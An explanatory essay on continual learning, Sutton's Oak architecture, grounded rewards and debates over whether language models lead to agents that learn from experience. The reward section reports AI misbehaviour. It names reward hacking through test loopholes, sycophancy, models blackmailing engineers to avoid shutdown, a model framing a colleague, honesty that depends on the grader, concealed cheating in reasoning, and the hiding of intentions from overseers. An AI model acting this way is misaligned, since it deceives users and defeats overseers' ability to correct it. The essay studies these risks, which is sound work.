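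Other researchers have reduced forgetting in existing kinds of language model. In 2025, a group at Meta gave a model a large store of memory slots. To teach it new facts, they updated only the slots that the model used much more for the new text than for ordinary text. The model's score on an older question-answering test fell by 11%. It fell by 89% when they taught the same facts by updating all the weights, and by 71% when they used LoRA, a common method that trains a small set of added weights.

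Also in 2025, researchers at MIT had a model write its own study notes on a passage and then trained it on them. They used reinforcement learning to reward notes that later helped it answer questions without seeing the passage. It answered 47% of the questions correctly, compared with 33.5% after training on the passage alone. But as it studied one passage after another, it got worse at questions about the earlier ones.

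In early 2026, MIT researchers used a model as its own teacher. The teacher had a demonstration in its context window. The same model without the demonstration wrote answers and learned to match the teacher's predictions on them. This moves what the demonstration teaches from the context into the weights. It also caused less forgetting than training the model to imitate the demonstrations, which fits the finding in *RL's Razor* that models forget less when they train on answers close to their own.

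### Losing the ability to learn

A network can also become worse at learning anything new, which researchers call loss of plasticity. Dohare, Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues (2024), in *Loss of plasticity in deep continual learning*, demonstrated it with ImageNet, a collection of photographs sorted into classes. They gave a network a long series of tasks, each requiring it to tell two classes apart, such as cats and houses. They trained the network on one pair, tested it on new photographs of that pair, and moved on to the next. The tasks did not get harder on average, so a falling score meant the network was learning less well.

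In *Maintaining Plasticity in Deep Continual Learning* (2023), an earlier version of the paper, a deep network's accuracy fell from 89% on an early task to 77% on the 2,000th, where guessing would score 50%. A network with a single layer also scores about 77%, so by then the deep network's extra layers added almost nothing to its accuracy.

Dohare and colleagues found the same problem in two other settings. In one, a network learned to recognise 5 kinds of object, then 10, and so on up to 100, with all the earlier photographs still available. By the end, its accuracy was about 5 percentage points below that of a network trained from scratch on all 100. In the other, a simulated four-legged robot learned to walk while the friction of the floor kept changing. Ordinary reinforcement learning did well at first and then got worse and worse.

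This problem arises in reinforcement learning even when the environment stays the same, because each change to the policy changes the data the agent learns from.

A new network starts with random weights, so its units respond to many different things, and training can build on whichever responses are useful. Over a long series of tasks, the network loses this variety. Some units stop responding to almost all inputs, others duplicate one another, and the weights grow so large that further learning is slow.

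Dohare and colleagues' remedy, continual backpropagation, keeps adding fresh units:

1. The network learns from each batch of examples in the usual way.
2. The algorithm updates a running score for each unit, $u \leftarrow 0.99\,u + 0.01\,|h| \sum_k |w_k|$, where $h$ is the unit's output and the $w_k$ are its outgoing weights. A unit scores low if it is rarely active or if later layers ignore it.
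3. From time to time, the algorithm replaces the lowest-scoring unit. The new unit gets random incoming weights, and outgoing weights of zero so that it doesn't disturb what the network already does.
4. The algorithm protects each new unit from replacement for a while, so that it has time to become useful.

Continual backpropagation replaces units slowly. In the test with 100 kinds of object, it replaced one unit in a 512-unit layer about every 200 updates, which was enough to preserve most of the network's ability to learn. On the ImageNet pairs, networks that used it kept learning well through thousands of tasks.

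Simpler remedies can also work. *Disentangling the Causes of Plasticity Loss in Neural Networks* (Lyle et al., 2024) traces the problem to several independent causes, so no single fix works everywhere. It reports that combining two standard techniques, layer normalisation (which rescales the activity within each layer) and weight decay (which shrinks the weights slightly at each step), was highly effective, including for agents learning Atari games.

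Whether it is better to replace single weights or whole units may also depend on the network. *Reinitializing weights vs units for maintaining plasticity in neural networks* (2025) found that replacing weights worked better when layers were small or used layer normalisation. Most language models use some form of layer normalisation, so continual backpropagation might need changes to suit them.

These experiments are good evidence that standard training loses plasticity, but they don't show that continual backpropagation prevents forgetting. The researchers tested each network only on its current task in the ImageNet pairs, and in the test with 100 kinds of object, the network kept training on the old photographs. Renewing units might make forgetting worse. A unit's usefulness score halves about every 69 updates while the unit is inactive, so a unit that the agent needs only for the client's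 annual accounts could score low enough by June to be renewed.

### Training on what users do

Some companies already train models on their customers' behaviour, though in batches. A user's next message often shows whether the last answer was good. Researchers at Cornell University tested this in 2024 with a game in which a person described abstract shapes and a model picked them out. If the person replied something like "no, the other one", the model later reread the conversation, inferred that its choice had been wrong, and trained on that judgement. Over several rounds and thousands of interactions, the share of games it completed rose from 31% to 82%, without anyone labelling the data.

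Programmers provide an even simpler signal when they accept or reject a suggested edit. The coding tool Cursor has a feature called Tab that predicts the programmer's next change. In 2025 its developers described training Tab by reinforcement learning on these decisions. In their example, an accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one costs 0.25 and staying silent earns 0. If the programmer will accept a suggestion with probability $p$, the expected reward for showing it is

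$$0.75\,p - 0.25\,(1-p) = p - 0.25$$

so the model should speak up only when it expects at least a 25% chance of acceptance. The policy-gradient update needs data from the current policy, so the developers released new versions to users several times a day.

The resulting model made 21% fewer suggestions, and programmers accepted a 28% larger share of them. The total number of accepted suggestions therefore hardly changed (0.79 × 1.28 = 1.01). The model had mainly learned when not to make a suggestion, which is useful to someone trying to concentrate but is different from learning to write better code.

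In 2026 Cursor applied a similar method to Composer, a model that carries out longer programming tasks, and released improved versions as often as every five hours. Compared with the previous version, Composer's edits stayed in users' code about 2% more often, and users sent about 3% fewer dissatisfied replies. These gains are small, but they may add up to large ones if a company can repeat them every few days. A model trained this way can learn to please its users rather than help them.

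Javed counts both Cursor models as continual learning, but an inefficient form of it. The large batches protect against forgetting, since no single user's data can change the weights much. For the same reason, a user who wants to teach the model something specific has to "fight with 100,000 other people" over what it learns.

### The Oak architecture

Sutton's proposal for an agent that learns everything from its own experience is called Oak, short for "options and knowledge". An option is a way of behaving and a rule for when to stop, such as "walk to the fridge and pull the handle until the door is open". Knowledge here means predictions of what will happen if the agent follows an option.

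In NeurIPS's *The Oak Architecture*, the abstract of a conference talk, Sutton describes an agent whose parts all learn continually and whose weights each have their own learned step size. The agent also invents its own concepts, in five steps. A household robot might go through them like this:

1. It constructs a new feature from what it senses, such as "the fridge door is open".
2. It sets itself the task of making that feature true.
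3. It learns an option that achieves this.
4. It learns a model of the option, which predicts where the robot will end up and how much reward it will collect on the way.
5. It plans with the model. To work out how to fetch milk, it can now treat opening the fridge as a single move, without thinking through every motor command.

All five steps run at the same time and never stop. The agent also keeps track of how useful each feature, option and model has been, and replaces the ones that don't help. Once the robot has a feature for "the fridge door is open", it can use that feature to build others, such as "breakfast is ready".

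The second step is harder than it looks, because a badly chosen task can produce a skill that doesn't help with planning. *Reward-Respecting Subtasks for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Sutton, Machado and colleagues, 2022) showed this in a small grid with two rooms joined by a doorway. Reaching the goal in the second room gave a reward of 1, but each step on a patch of floor between the start and the doorway gave a reward of −1. An agent told to reach the doorway as fast as possible learned to walk straight across the patch. When the task instead counted the ordinary rewards along the way and added a bonus for stopping at the doorway, the agent learned to go round. Planning with a model of this second skill was much faster than planning with single steps alone, while planning with a model of the first was slower.

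This demonstration covers only part of Oak. The researchers ran the steps one after another, and in the two-room comparison they gave the planner accurate models instead of having it learn them. *Rich Sutton’s OaK Architecture Summary* (2025), a blog post on one of Sutton's talks, lists two missing pieces: a reliable way for deep networks to learn continually, and a good way to generate new features. Most of the other parts depend on these, because an agent that forgets can't maintain its models, and an agent that never generates the feature "the fridge door is open" will never learn to open the door.

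In the Sequoia interview, Sutton went further and said that nobody in the field had yet built a system that learns a model and then plans with it. That claim is too strong, because in 2019 DeepMind's MuZero learned its own models of Go, chess and Atari games and used them to plan. Javed's narrower claim, that no system does this with abstractions it has discovered itself, is easier to defend, since MuZero's model predicts one move at a time.

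### Oak Lab

In July 2026 Sutton and Javed left Keen Technologies, the AI company of the video-game programmer John Carmack, to found Oak Lab. Sutton wrote in the announcement that current deep learning methods are "weak and inefficient" and need fundamentally new ideas (Constantin, 2026, *Richard Sutton leaves Carmack to start his own AI lab*). The lab's algorithms are meant to learn from each event as it happens, without storing or replaying data (Nichols, 2026, *AI pioneer Richard Sutton founds new research lab*). The lab's long-term goal is an agent with a trillion parameters that learns and plans on 20 watts, about as much power as a human brain uses.

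Javed concedes that this is impossible with current technology, because just keeping a trillion parameters in memory would probably take more than 20 watts. He thinks it could be possible in five to ten years. Sutton reasons that if computers double in efficiency every 18 months, they will improve a hundredfold in ten years, so the lab would need an agent that runs on 2,000 watts today. If efficiency doubled only every two years, the improvement would be 32-fold, and today's agent would have to run on 640 watts.

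Sutton hopes to have much better continual deep learning within "the next couple years". He is more cautious about the whole Oak architecture, which he admitted at a conference in Shanghai that July could not be built yet. He also said there that human-level general intelligence might take 5, 10 or even 20 years, according to 胡 (2026), in *图灵奖得主理查德·萨顿*. Asked at the same event when learning from experience would have its "ChatGPT moment", he gave a 10% chance that people will understand intelligence at a deep level by 2030 and a 50% chance that they will by 2040, as 金 (2026) reports in *“经验时代”的ChatGPT时刻何时到来？*.

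## Where the reward comes from and what can go wrong with it

An agent that never stops learning needs a reward for as long as it runs, and few everyday goals have a test of success as clear as checkmate. Silver and Sutton distinguish between human prejudgement and grounded reward. If a doctor rates a health assistant's advice before the patient has followed it, the rating is a prejudgement. A fall in the patient's resting heart rate over the next two months is a grounded reward, because it measures the advice's effect. Silver and Sutton think the world has many signals that agents could use as grounded rewards, including profit, exam results, sales, likes and energy consumption.

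### What counts as grounded

A grounded reward can still come from a person. Silver and Sutton give the example of a user who reports whether a cake was tasty. This report and a rating of the recipe are both opinions and differ only in timing. The report measures a consequence, unlike the rating, because the user gives it after eating the cake.

A thumbs-up for a chatbot's reply is harder to classify. If the goal is a reply that the user enjoys reading, the thumbs-up measures success directly. But if the user asked whether to leave their job, they rate the advice before acting on it, so the thumbs-up reflects their guess about how good the advice is, not its results.

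A Spanish exam score is a measured result, but a tutor can raise it by drilling a student on past papers, even if the student still can't order lunch in Spanish. Passing a unit test shows only that a program gave the right output for the inputs in the test. If the tests for a sorting program use three lists, a program that just stores the sorted versions of those lists will pass, even though it can't sort.

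Whether a signal is grounded therefore depends on the goal, and a grounded signal may still be only a stand-in for what the user wants.

### Rating advice before and after the outcome

In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) measured how much the timing of a rating matters. They trained two versions of a shopping chatbot that could see product features hidden from the shopper. Simulated shoppers judged one version right after the conversation and the other after finding out whether their purchase met their needs. Then 200 people each shopped with one version and rated it at both points, on a scale from 1 to 5.

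| When the simulated shoppers judged the chatbot | People's rating after the chat | People's rating after the outcome | Regret rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the outcome | 3.74 | 2.65 | 64% |
| After the outcome | 3.69 | 3.71 | 23% |

At first, people liked the two chatbots about equally. But the version trained on immediate judgements had learned to raise false hopes. In one example, it told a shopper who needed an 8K screen that two of the products had one, when none did.

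A language model simulated the outcomes shown in training. This can work even if the simulation is sometimes wrong, because its errors don't depend on what the chatbot told the shopper. The chatbot therefore gains nothing by making false promises. However, these purchases had a clear requirement and a quick result. Someone who asks whether to leave their job may not know for years whether the advice was good, and a simulation of those years would be far less reliable.

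### A reward with two levels

A single fixed reward would make an agent hard to direct, since the same user may want help with fitness today and with Spanish tomorrow. Silver and Sutton sketch a two-level solution. At the lower level, a neural network combines measured signals into a reward that suits the user's goal. For "improve my fitness", the reward might depend on heart rate, sleep and steps. At the upper level, the user's feedback adjusts the network.

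They don't give a formula, so the numbers here are invented. Suppose the network starts with

$$R = 0.5 \times \text{steps per day (thousands)} + \text{hours of sleep} - 0.1 \times \text{resting heart rate}$$

and the user has a sore knee. The agent could recommend any of the following plans.

| Plan | Steps per day | Hours of sleep | Resting heart rate | Reward at first | Reward after a complaint |
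|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 6,000 | 7 | 70 | 3.0 | 0.6 |
| Brisk walks | 9,000 | 7.5 | 66 | 5.4 | 1.8 |
| Long runs | 20,000 | 6 | 64 | 9.6 | 1.6 |
| A sedative every night | 5,000 | 10 | 68 | 5.7 | 3.7 |

The agent gets the most reward by persuading the user to go on long runs, because the tracker records steps but not pain. The user complains, and the network cuts the weight on steps from 0.5 to 0.1. Walking now scores higher than running, which fixes that problem, but the sedative now scores twice as much as walking. The tracker records drugged sleep as healthy sleep, and a user who feels rested may not complain for months.

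### Byrnes's objection

Steven Byrnes, who researches how to make reinforcement learning agents safe, agrees with Silver and Sutton that powerful AI will learn mainly from experience. But in *“The Era of Experience” has an unsolved technical alignment problem* (2025), he argues that their plan would produce an agent that doesn't care whether people live or die. His argument has five main premises:

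1. An agent can raise any measured signal in ways nobody wanted. If the reward counts steps on a tracker, the agent can attach the tracker to a paint shaker. If it counts the user's approval, the agent can force the user to approve.
2. Even a reward function without loopholes would not fully determine what the agent tries to do. The agent judges its plans with a learned value function, which can be wrong about a kind of plan it has never tried. The reward corrects the error afterwards, but that is too late if the plan was to copy itself to another computer.
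3. Designers now fix such faults by switching the agent off, changing the reward and training it again. This stops working once an agent plans well enough to treat being switched off as one more obstacle, for instance by hiding what it intends to do.
4. Such an agent has no built-in reason to be kind. By watching people it can learn what they want, but that doesn't make it want the same things. Most people have innate social drives, and language models pick up human habits from text. An agent that learns from heart rates and exam scores has neither.
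5. User feedback can't make the agent safe if every reward function it can choose from is dangerous. Byrnes imagines feedback that sets the weights on 100 signals, and calls the range of possible rewards "a 100-dimensional snake pit".

If all five are true, the agent will cooperate only for as long as cooperation serves its own goals.

The fifth premise depends on the first holding for every possible combination of signals. Byrnes supports this with examples and a challenge to write down a reward function, which he will then explain how an agent could exploit. The challenge is reasonable, but it isn't a proof. Also, a loophole only matters if the agent finds it. Reward strengthens behaviour the agent has tried, and a fitness assistant may never have tried threatening anyone.

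Byrnes answers that a good enough planner can work out that threats would succeed before trying any. It therefore matters a great deal how well the agent can plan beyond its own experience. Silver and Sutton want agents that discover strategies no human has thought of, so they can't easily assume that their agents will miss the harmful ones.

Rewarding the agent only for short-term results might make extreme plans less attractive. Byrnes accepts this, but points out that it would also give up the long-term planning that Silver and Sutton hope for. In *Foom & Doom 2* he predicts that reward hacking will return as a serious problem because reward functions are written in code, not in natural language. A designer could have a language model judge the agent's behaviour against written instructions, but the agent could exploit the judge's mistakes, just as policies exploit errors in reward models.

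### Correcting the reward over time

Silver and Sutton's chapter already contained a partial answer, which is that designers can often correct a bad reward function step by step. In a well-known thought experiment, an AI told to make paperclips uses up the whole Earth to make them. Silver and Sutton suggest that signs of human concern could change the reward long before that happened. People similarly revise the goals they set each other when someone exploits a loophole. Silver and Sutton add that, as with people, there is "no guarantee of perfect alignment".

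They also expect the physical world to slow dangerous progress, because a drug trial takes time however clever the agent is. But they accept that agents acting alone for long periods give people fewer chances to step in.

This answer works for an agent that lets people correct it, as the fitness agent did, but it doesn't address Byrnes's third premise, in which the agent prevents the correction or influences the signs of concern. *Experience Is More Than Reward* (2026), an essay that supports learning from experience, argues that an agent adapting to human concern could also learn when people are watching and which actions make them intervene. The essay adds that Silver and Sutton never explain which signal should take priority when two conflict.

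### What happens when approval is the reward

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, that made it noticeably more sycophantic. The model flattered users, encouraged their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The company believes this and other changes weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

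OpenAI's tests did not reveal the problem. The model did well on the standard evaluations, and the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers said its behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI released it because the user data was positive. The user trial could not expose a model that was too eager to please, because it relied on much the same kind of approval as the new reward.

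OpenAI finished releasing the update on 25 April and began to withdraw it three days later. Several things had changed at once, so we can't tell how much damage the ratings alone did. But the episode shows that people can still correct a bad reward after release, at least when the model doesn't resist and the fault is obvious within days.

Signals based on what people do, rather than what they say they like, can also encourage dishonesty. *Moloch's Bargain* (El and Zou, 2025) used two 8-billion-parameter models to write sales pitches, campaign messages and social media posts. Simulated audiences chose between pairs of messages, and the models were trained on the winners. Another model checked the messages for problems such as false claims and incitement.

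Harmful content increased in 18 of 20 comparisons, though often from a low level. The share of posts containing disinformation rose from 1.7% to 4.8% for one model but fell from 7.8% to 5.5% for the other. Real people comparing product descriptions by one of the models preferred those from the trained version 56% of the time.

Silver and Sutton list both sales and likes as grounded signals. A sale is a measured result for the seller but a prejudgement by the customer, who pays before using the product.

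### Cheating on automatic checks

A model can't raise its reward by flattering a program that checks its code, but it can still cheat the check. This is an example of reward hacking, in which an agent gets a high reward in a way its designers did not want. In November 2025, Anthropic reported that models that learned to hack rewards on the company's own coding tasks also began to misbehave in unrelated tests.

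At the UK's AI Security Institute, Golechha, Black and Bloom tried to reproduce this result with open models in *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*. Their coding tasks had three loopholes. A program could exit before the tests checked anything, return an object that compares as equal to every correct answer, or change the test report to "passed".

When the prompt described the loopholes and asked the models not to use them, all four models still learned to use them in most runs. The wider misbehaviour was less consistent. After one run, a 7-billion-parameter model framed a colleague in 65% of trials of a test designed to tempt it. But a 120-billion-parameter model's behaviour hardly worsened in the runs with this prompt. Reward hacking can therefore lead to wider misbehaviour in systems other than Anthropic's, but it doesn't always.

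One reason it might spread is that the model learns a general lesson, such as "do whatever gets the reward". According to *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, the problem is more serious in language models than in earlier agents partly because they can reason about how they are evaluated. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, found a way to test how much a model's behaviour depends on what it thinks its grader wants:

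1. They train one copy of the model on invented documents, which state that the grader rewards one coding style while OpenAI's leadership prefers another.
2. They train a second copy on documents that state the reverse.
3. They measure how often each copy uses the first style.

If the copies use that style 70% and 20% of the time, the gap is 50 percentage points in the grader's favour. A model unaffected by either preference would show no gap.

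The researchers tested versions of OpenAI's o3 model from different stages of reinforcement learning, before any safety training. The gap tended to grow as training went on. In another test, the model promised not to use a certain tool, then found it couldn't finish the task without it. Whether the late version kept its promise depended heavily on whether it believed the grader rewarded honesty. A model like this could do well in a safety test because it expects honesty to earn a high score, and then behave differently when nobody is grading it.

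### Is imitation safer?

Byrnes's fourth premise implies that models trained on human text have an advantage. They imitate people without needing a reason to, and most people are not ruthless, so Byrnes takes a language model's apparent kindness as some evidence that it isn't secretly indifferent. He makes an exception for behaviour that comes from reinforcement learning on tasks, which he associates with the more ruthless conduct of some recent models.

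Human text also contains lies, prejudice and manipulation. Before El and Zou trained their models to win votes, about a quarter of the models' campaign messages already contained populist rhetoric, and 5% to 6% contained disinformation. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes tests in fictional scenarios where models from several companies sometimes blackmailed engineers to avoid being shut down. The models may have learned this from the many stories people have written about blackmail, but all these models had also been through further training, so the tests alone can't show where the behaviour came from.

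Imitation may also make a model's reasoning easier to check, because the model reasons in human language. Silver and Sutton accept that agents that move away from human ways of thinking may be harder to interpret. R1-Zero's reasoning, for example, mixed English and Chinese and was hard to read.

But readable reasoning can be misleading. In September 2026, Anthropic analysed an incident in which Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious software package to a public website during a security exercise. The model kept writing that it was in a simulation. When the investigators reran parts of the episode with clearer signs that the internet was real, the model still attacked and stopped only when the evidence was unmistakable. One of Anthropic's monitors would have missed the incident because it treated the model's reasoning as correct. Anthropic found no single cause in the model's training.

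Golechha and colleagues found something similar when they trained a model with a KL penalty, which keeps a model close to its original behaviour. The penalised model still learned to cheat, but its written reasoning described an honest attempt to solve the problem. Without the penalty, the model was more likely to write openly about cheating. The penalty therefore made the model harder to understand in this experiment, although a designer might expect it to do the opposite.

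Reinforcement can also undo good behaviour learned earlier if it rewards the opposite. In *It's Just a Small Weapon*, Khursheed, Morris and Roger (2026) trained a 20-billion-parameter model to follow a written set of rules, using documents, examples and some reinforcement. They then rewarded it for answering harmful requests disguised as maths problems. After 60 steps, it gave harmful answers to 60% of such requests, compared with 82% for the same model without the training in rules. After 120 steps, the two models differed little.

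The reasoning of the model trained on rules also included excuses for why the rules did not apply in 92% of its harmful answers, compared with 34% for the other model. In one case, the excuse was that a home-made knife was "just a small weapon". The rules still had some effect. A model trained on them and then rewarded for cheating at coding cheated less on written tasks than one that had never learned them.

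Starting an agent off by imitating people is probably safer than rewarding it from scratch for a measured signal such as heart rate, because human behaviour includes some restraint that the signal lacks. But this advantage depends on what the model imitates and on what later training rewards. *Alignment Risks from Capability-Seeking RL Training* found that when one model learned to exploit flaws in its training tasks, other models could learn the same tricks by imitating its answers, so training only by imitation can still pass on reward hacking. In several cases, the tricks lasted longer in models that had learned them through reinforcement than in models that had learned them by imitation.

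## Do language models lead toward or away from agents that learn for themselves?

Imitating people may make an agent safer, but Sutton thinks it is a poor way to make one intelligent. His criticism of language models combines three claims that need separate answers:

- Pretraining is not enough. A network that only predicts text will never become a fully capable agent.
- Reinforcement doesn't fix this. Training a text-predicting network further on rewards is still the wrong road.
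- Human text is a bad place to start, even for an agent that will later learn from its own experience.

Few researchers now dispute the claim about pretraining, and the leading developers all follow pretraining with reinforcement learning. *Highlights from Ilya Sutskever's November 2025 interview* (2025) reports that Sutskever, who co-founded OpenAI, calls 2020 to 2025 an age of scaling and expects another age of research from 2026. But someone can accept all this and still think that a text-trained network is the best starting point for learning from reward.

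### Sutton's argument

In September 2025 the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, in the interview *Richard Sutton*, asked him what language models are missing. His answers amount to an argument with five premises:

1. Intelligence requires a goal about the world. Sutton likes the computer scientist John McCarthy's definition of intelligence as the computational part of the ability to achieve goals.
2. Predicting text provides no such goal, because the predictions don't change what comes next.
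3. Without a goal, nothing a system says is right or wrong. Text therefore can't give it prior knowledge, because there is no truth for that knowledge to be about.
4. The world is too big to learn in advance, so an agent has to keep learning throughout its life.
5. Methods that rely on human knowledge have repeatedly lost to methods that improve with more computation and experience.

If the premises about goals and lifelong learning are right, language models lack something basic. The premise about history is a reason to expect that researchers who start from human text will struggle to add the missing part later.

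### Does a text predictor have a goal?

Patel suggested that predicting the next token is itself a goal. Sutton replied that the same tokens arrive whatever the network predicts, so the network influences nothing. About a week later, Patel argued in *Some thoughts on the Sutton interview* that imitation is reinforcement learning with very short episodes. In each episode, the network guesses a token and gets a reward that depends on how well it predicted the true one.

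The comparison can be made exact. Suppose a network draws a token at random from its own probabilities and receives a reward of 1 if it matches the true token $x^*$, and 0 otherwise. The average policy-gradient update is then

$$\pi(x^*)\,\nabla \ln \pi(x^*)$$

while the update in pretraining is $\nabla \ln \pi(x^*)$. Both point in the same direction, but the pretraining update is larger by a factor of $1/\pi(x^*)$. If the network gives the true token a probability of one in 1,000, it needs about 1,000 guesses to learn as much as pretraining teaches it in one step. The two methods also end up in different places. If writers continue a sentence with "tea" 60% of the time and "coffee" 40% of the time, pretraining leads to those proportions, but a network rewarded for matches learns to say "tea" every time.

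So imitation and reinforcement are closely related, as Patel says. This doesn't answer Sutton's objection, though, because the network can't learn from the consequences of its guesses. Each episode lasts one token, and the next word in the training text stays the same whatever the network guessed.

Patel's better reply in the interview was that developers don't stop at pretraining. A model that wins a gold medal at the Mathematical Olympiad seems to have the goal of solving the problems. Sutton accepted that such a system can have the goal of finding a proof. But he said mathematics is mostly computation with known rules, like planning, whereas an agent has to learn what its actions do in the physical world.

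Once Sutton accepts this, his objection about the lack of a goal applies to pretraining but not to every system that contains a language model. The mathematical results of 2026 can't settle the rest of his reply, because a proof checker's rules are known in advance. Robots are a better test, and Physical Intelligence's espresso-making robot shows that a text-trained network can learn from physical consequences that nobody has written down as rules. But people chose its tasks and judged its attempts, so it doesn't show that such a network could work out for itself how to act in an unfamiliar world.

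McCarthy's definition doesn't require the goal to be the system's own. A program that finds a proof because a user asked for one has still achieved a goal by computation. Sutton can reserve the word "intelligent" for systems with goals of their own, but we can't infer from that choice of words what other systems can do.

### What prior knowledge is about

A prior is what a learner believes before it sees the evidence. Patel proposed that pretraining gives a model a good prior about how to approach problems, which experience can then improve. Sutton objected, "To be a prior for something, there has to be a real thing." A chess player's belief that castling early is wise can be right or wrong because a game has a winner. Sutton said that text prediction has no right thing to say, because its target is whatever somebody did say.

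The objection holds only if nobody ever supplies a standard of success. The formula for the best policy in RLHF has the same form as Bayes' rule, with the text-trained model as the prior and the reward in place of the evidence. Before it is trained on reward, a model checks its arithmetic only because it learned to imitate writers who did. If correct answers are then rewarded and checking produces more of them, the habit was a useful initial guess about how to get answers right.

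Patel compares Sutton's position to telling someone pasteurising milk to stop boiling it because people will want it cold. He thinks whether a language model's knowledge is about the world or only about people matters less than whether that knowledge helps the model start learning from real results.

There is good evidence that starting from a language model helps. In *Andrej Karpathy*, Karpathy told Patel about Universe, a project he worked on in OpenAI's early years. His agent used a keyboard and mouse to operate web pages. Pressing keys at random almost never earned it a reward, so it had almost nothing to learn from, however much computation it used. Karpathy now thinks the attempt came far too early. Developers today train computer-using agents on top of language models, which have already learned what a "Submit" button is for.

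This undermines the premise that text can't provide prior knowledge, which holds for a language model only until it has a task with a measurable result. It doesn't prove that the other approach could never work, because computers and algorithms have also improved since then.

### Surprise and learning on the job

Sutton also told Patel that language models make no real prediction about what a person will say in reply. Taken literally, this is wrong, because a language model can assign a probability to each word of a user's reply, just as it does to the words it writes itself. Sutton's more careful point was that an unexpected reply doesn't change the model, so it is never surprised in the sense that matters to him.

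Suppose a model gives a certain reply a probability of one in 1,000, and the user sends that reply. The model takes it into account for the rest of the conversation, because the reply is now in its context window. In a new conversation a week later, the model will give the reply the same probability as before, unless someone has saved a note or retrained it. An agent that learned from its own experience would by then expect the reply.

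In his interview with Karpathy, Patel estimated how much a language model stores per token in its weights and in its context. Meta trained the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 on 15 trillion tokens, so its weights have room for only about 0.07 bits per training token. When the model reads a conversation, it stores about 320 kilobytes per token, roughly 35 million times as much. Karpathy compares the weights to a hazy recollection of something read a year ago and the context to working memory. Patel's figures measure storage space, not understanding, but they help explain why a model can adapt quickly within a conversation yet keep nothing from it.

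The premise that an agent has to keep learning therefore stands, and both Patel and Karpathy accept that current models fall short here. They disagree with Sutton about the remedy. Patel points out that a reward at the end of a long task carries very little information, perhaps about one bit for tens of thousands of tokens. He suggests letting a model decide when to train on what it has seen, and rewarding it when the training helps. Sutton answers that, as well as learning from reward, an agent should learn a model of what its actions lead to, which every observation can correct.

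A network trained on text might be able to keep learning afterwards. Khurram Javed, Sutton's co-founder at Oak Lab, told Sequoia Capital that developers can do as much pretraining as they like, but that he disagrees with stopping the learning there. Even a network trained from the beginning with his and Sutton's new algorithms could learn from text on the internet, so the need for continual learning is not a reason to avoid starting with text.

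### The ten-year reward

Patel also asked Sutton how an agent could learn to build a company when the payoff may take ten years. Sutton answered with temporal-difference learning, in which signing a first customer raises the founder's estimate of eventual success, and this rise immediately reinforces whatever led to the sale. In *Animals vs Ghosts*, a response to the interview, Karpathy (2025) was not convinced and suspected that people do something other than reinforcement learning.

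Temporal-difference learning explains how an estimate can guide behaviour before the final result, but it is harder to explain where the founder's estimate comes from. A backgammon program learns which positions are promising from many thousands of finished games, while most founders have never sold a company before. They may generalise from their own smaller projects, but much of what they know about customers and investors comes from other people's advice and stories. An agent in the same position would have good reason to start from human text, even if it used Sutton's temporal-difference algorithm for everything afterwards.

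Sutton doubts that today's networks generalise well enough to do this. He told Patel that gradient descent, the method that adjusts a network's weights, finds a solution to the training problems but has no tendency to find one that also works on other problems. When a network transfers its skills to new problems, he credits the researchers who adjusted it until it did. Patel replied that coding models now choose better designs from the many that would work.

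Some evidence about language models complicates Sutton's claim. *RL's Razor* found that reinforcement learning tends to converge on the successful behaviour closest to what a model already does. The solution therefore depends on where training starts, and a network that starts with sensible behaviour is more likely to reach a sensible solution. Human text may supply some of what Sutton says the algorithm lacks.

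### The bitter lesson

The historical premise comes from *The Bitter Lesson*, a short essay in which Sutton (2019) argued that over 70 years of AI research, general methods that make use of computation had turned out to be "the most effective, and by a large margin". Computation keeps getting cheaper, but researchers tend to work as if the amount available were fixed, which makes building in human knowledge look like the best way to improve a system. This helps for a while, until methods based on search and learning overtake it, as happened in chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision.

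Many people who build language models think the essay supports their approach. They replaced decades of handwritten grammar rules with one general objective, and performance kept rising as they added computation. Sutton disagrees because the computation is used to learn from what people wrote. He later told Sequoia Capital that language models are both a positive and a negative example. They allowed an enormous increase in scale, but the internet is finite, and relying on it may eventually hold them back.

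Karpathy largely agrees with the negative half. People wrote the pretraining text, chose the fine-tuning examples and designed the practice tasks for reinforcement learning. Patel adds that a language model uses most of its computation while serving users, when it learns nothing. By the essay's standard, that is a waste. Pretraining therefore fits the lesson when compared with handwritten rules, but may be an exception when compared with learning from experience.

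Developers hope to get past the limits of internet data with synthetic data, which programs or other models generate. Sutton calls this "a big mistake" because any simulator is tiny compared with the world. Javed adds that someone has to decide which synthetic data are worth having. For example, a company training a drone to navigate by echolocation would first need experts who understood the problem well enough to generate the right data, unless the drone learned from its own flights.

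Javed's objection is weaker when a program can do the checking. Absolute Zero didn't need experts to approve each new problem because a Python interpreter could check them. The echolocating drone has no such program, but it can't learn by crashing thousands of times either, so a rough simulator may still be worth having.

### Does a human start slow later learning?

The bitter lesson predicts that learning from experience will eventually beat relying on human knowledge, but it doesn't settle whether an agent should start with human knowledge and then learn from experience. As an invented example, suppose each doubling of computation adds 2 points to the score of an agent that learns only from text and 8 points to the score of one that learns only from experience. An agent that starts with text and then learns from experience might also gain 8 points per doubling, or it might gain only 4 because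 human habits slow its learning.

| How the agent learns | At the start | After 5 doublings | After 10 doublings | After 15 doublings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text only | 50 | 60 | 70 | 80 |
| Experience only | 0 | 40 | 80 | 120 |
| Text, then experience, at full speed | 50 | 90 | 130 | 170 |
| Text, then experience, at half speed | 50 | 70 | 90 | 110 |

Learning from experience alone overtakes learning from text alone after about eight doublings, as the bitter lesson predicts. But it overtakes the mixture of the two only if starting with human text slows later learning from experience. Sutton's case against starting with text depends on this slowing. He told Patel that starting with human knowledge didn't have to be bad in principle, but that in practice "it has always turned out to be bad". He suggested that this happens because people get locked into the approach they know, though he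 admitted he was speculating about the cause.

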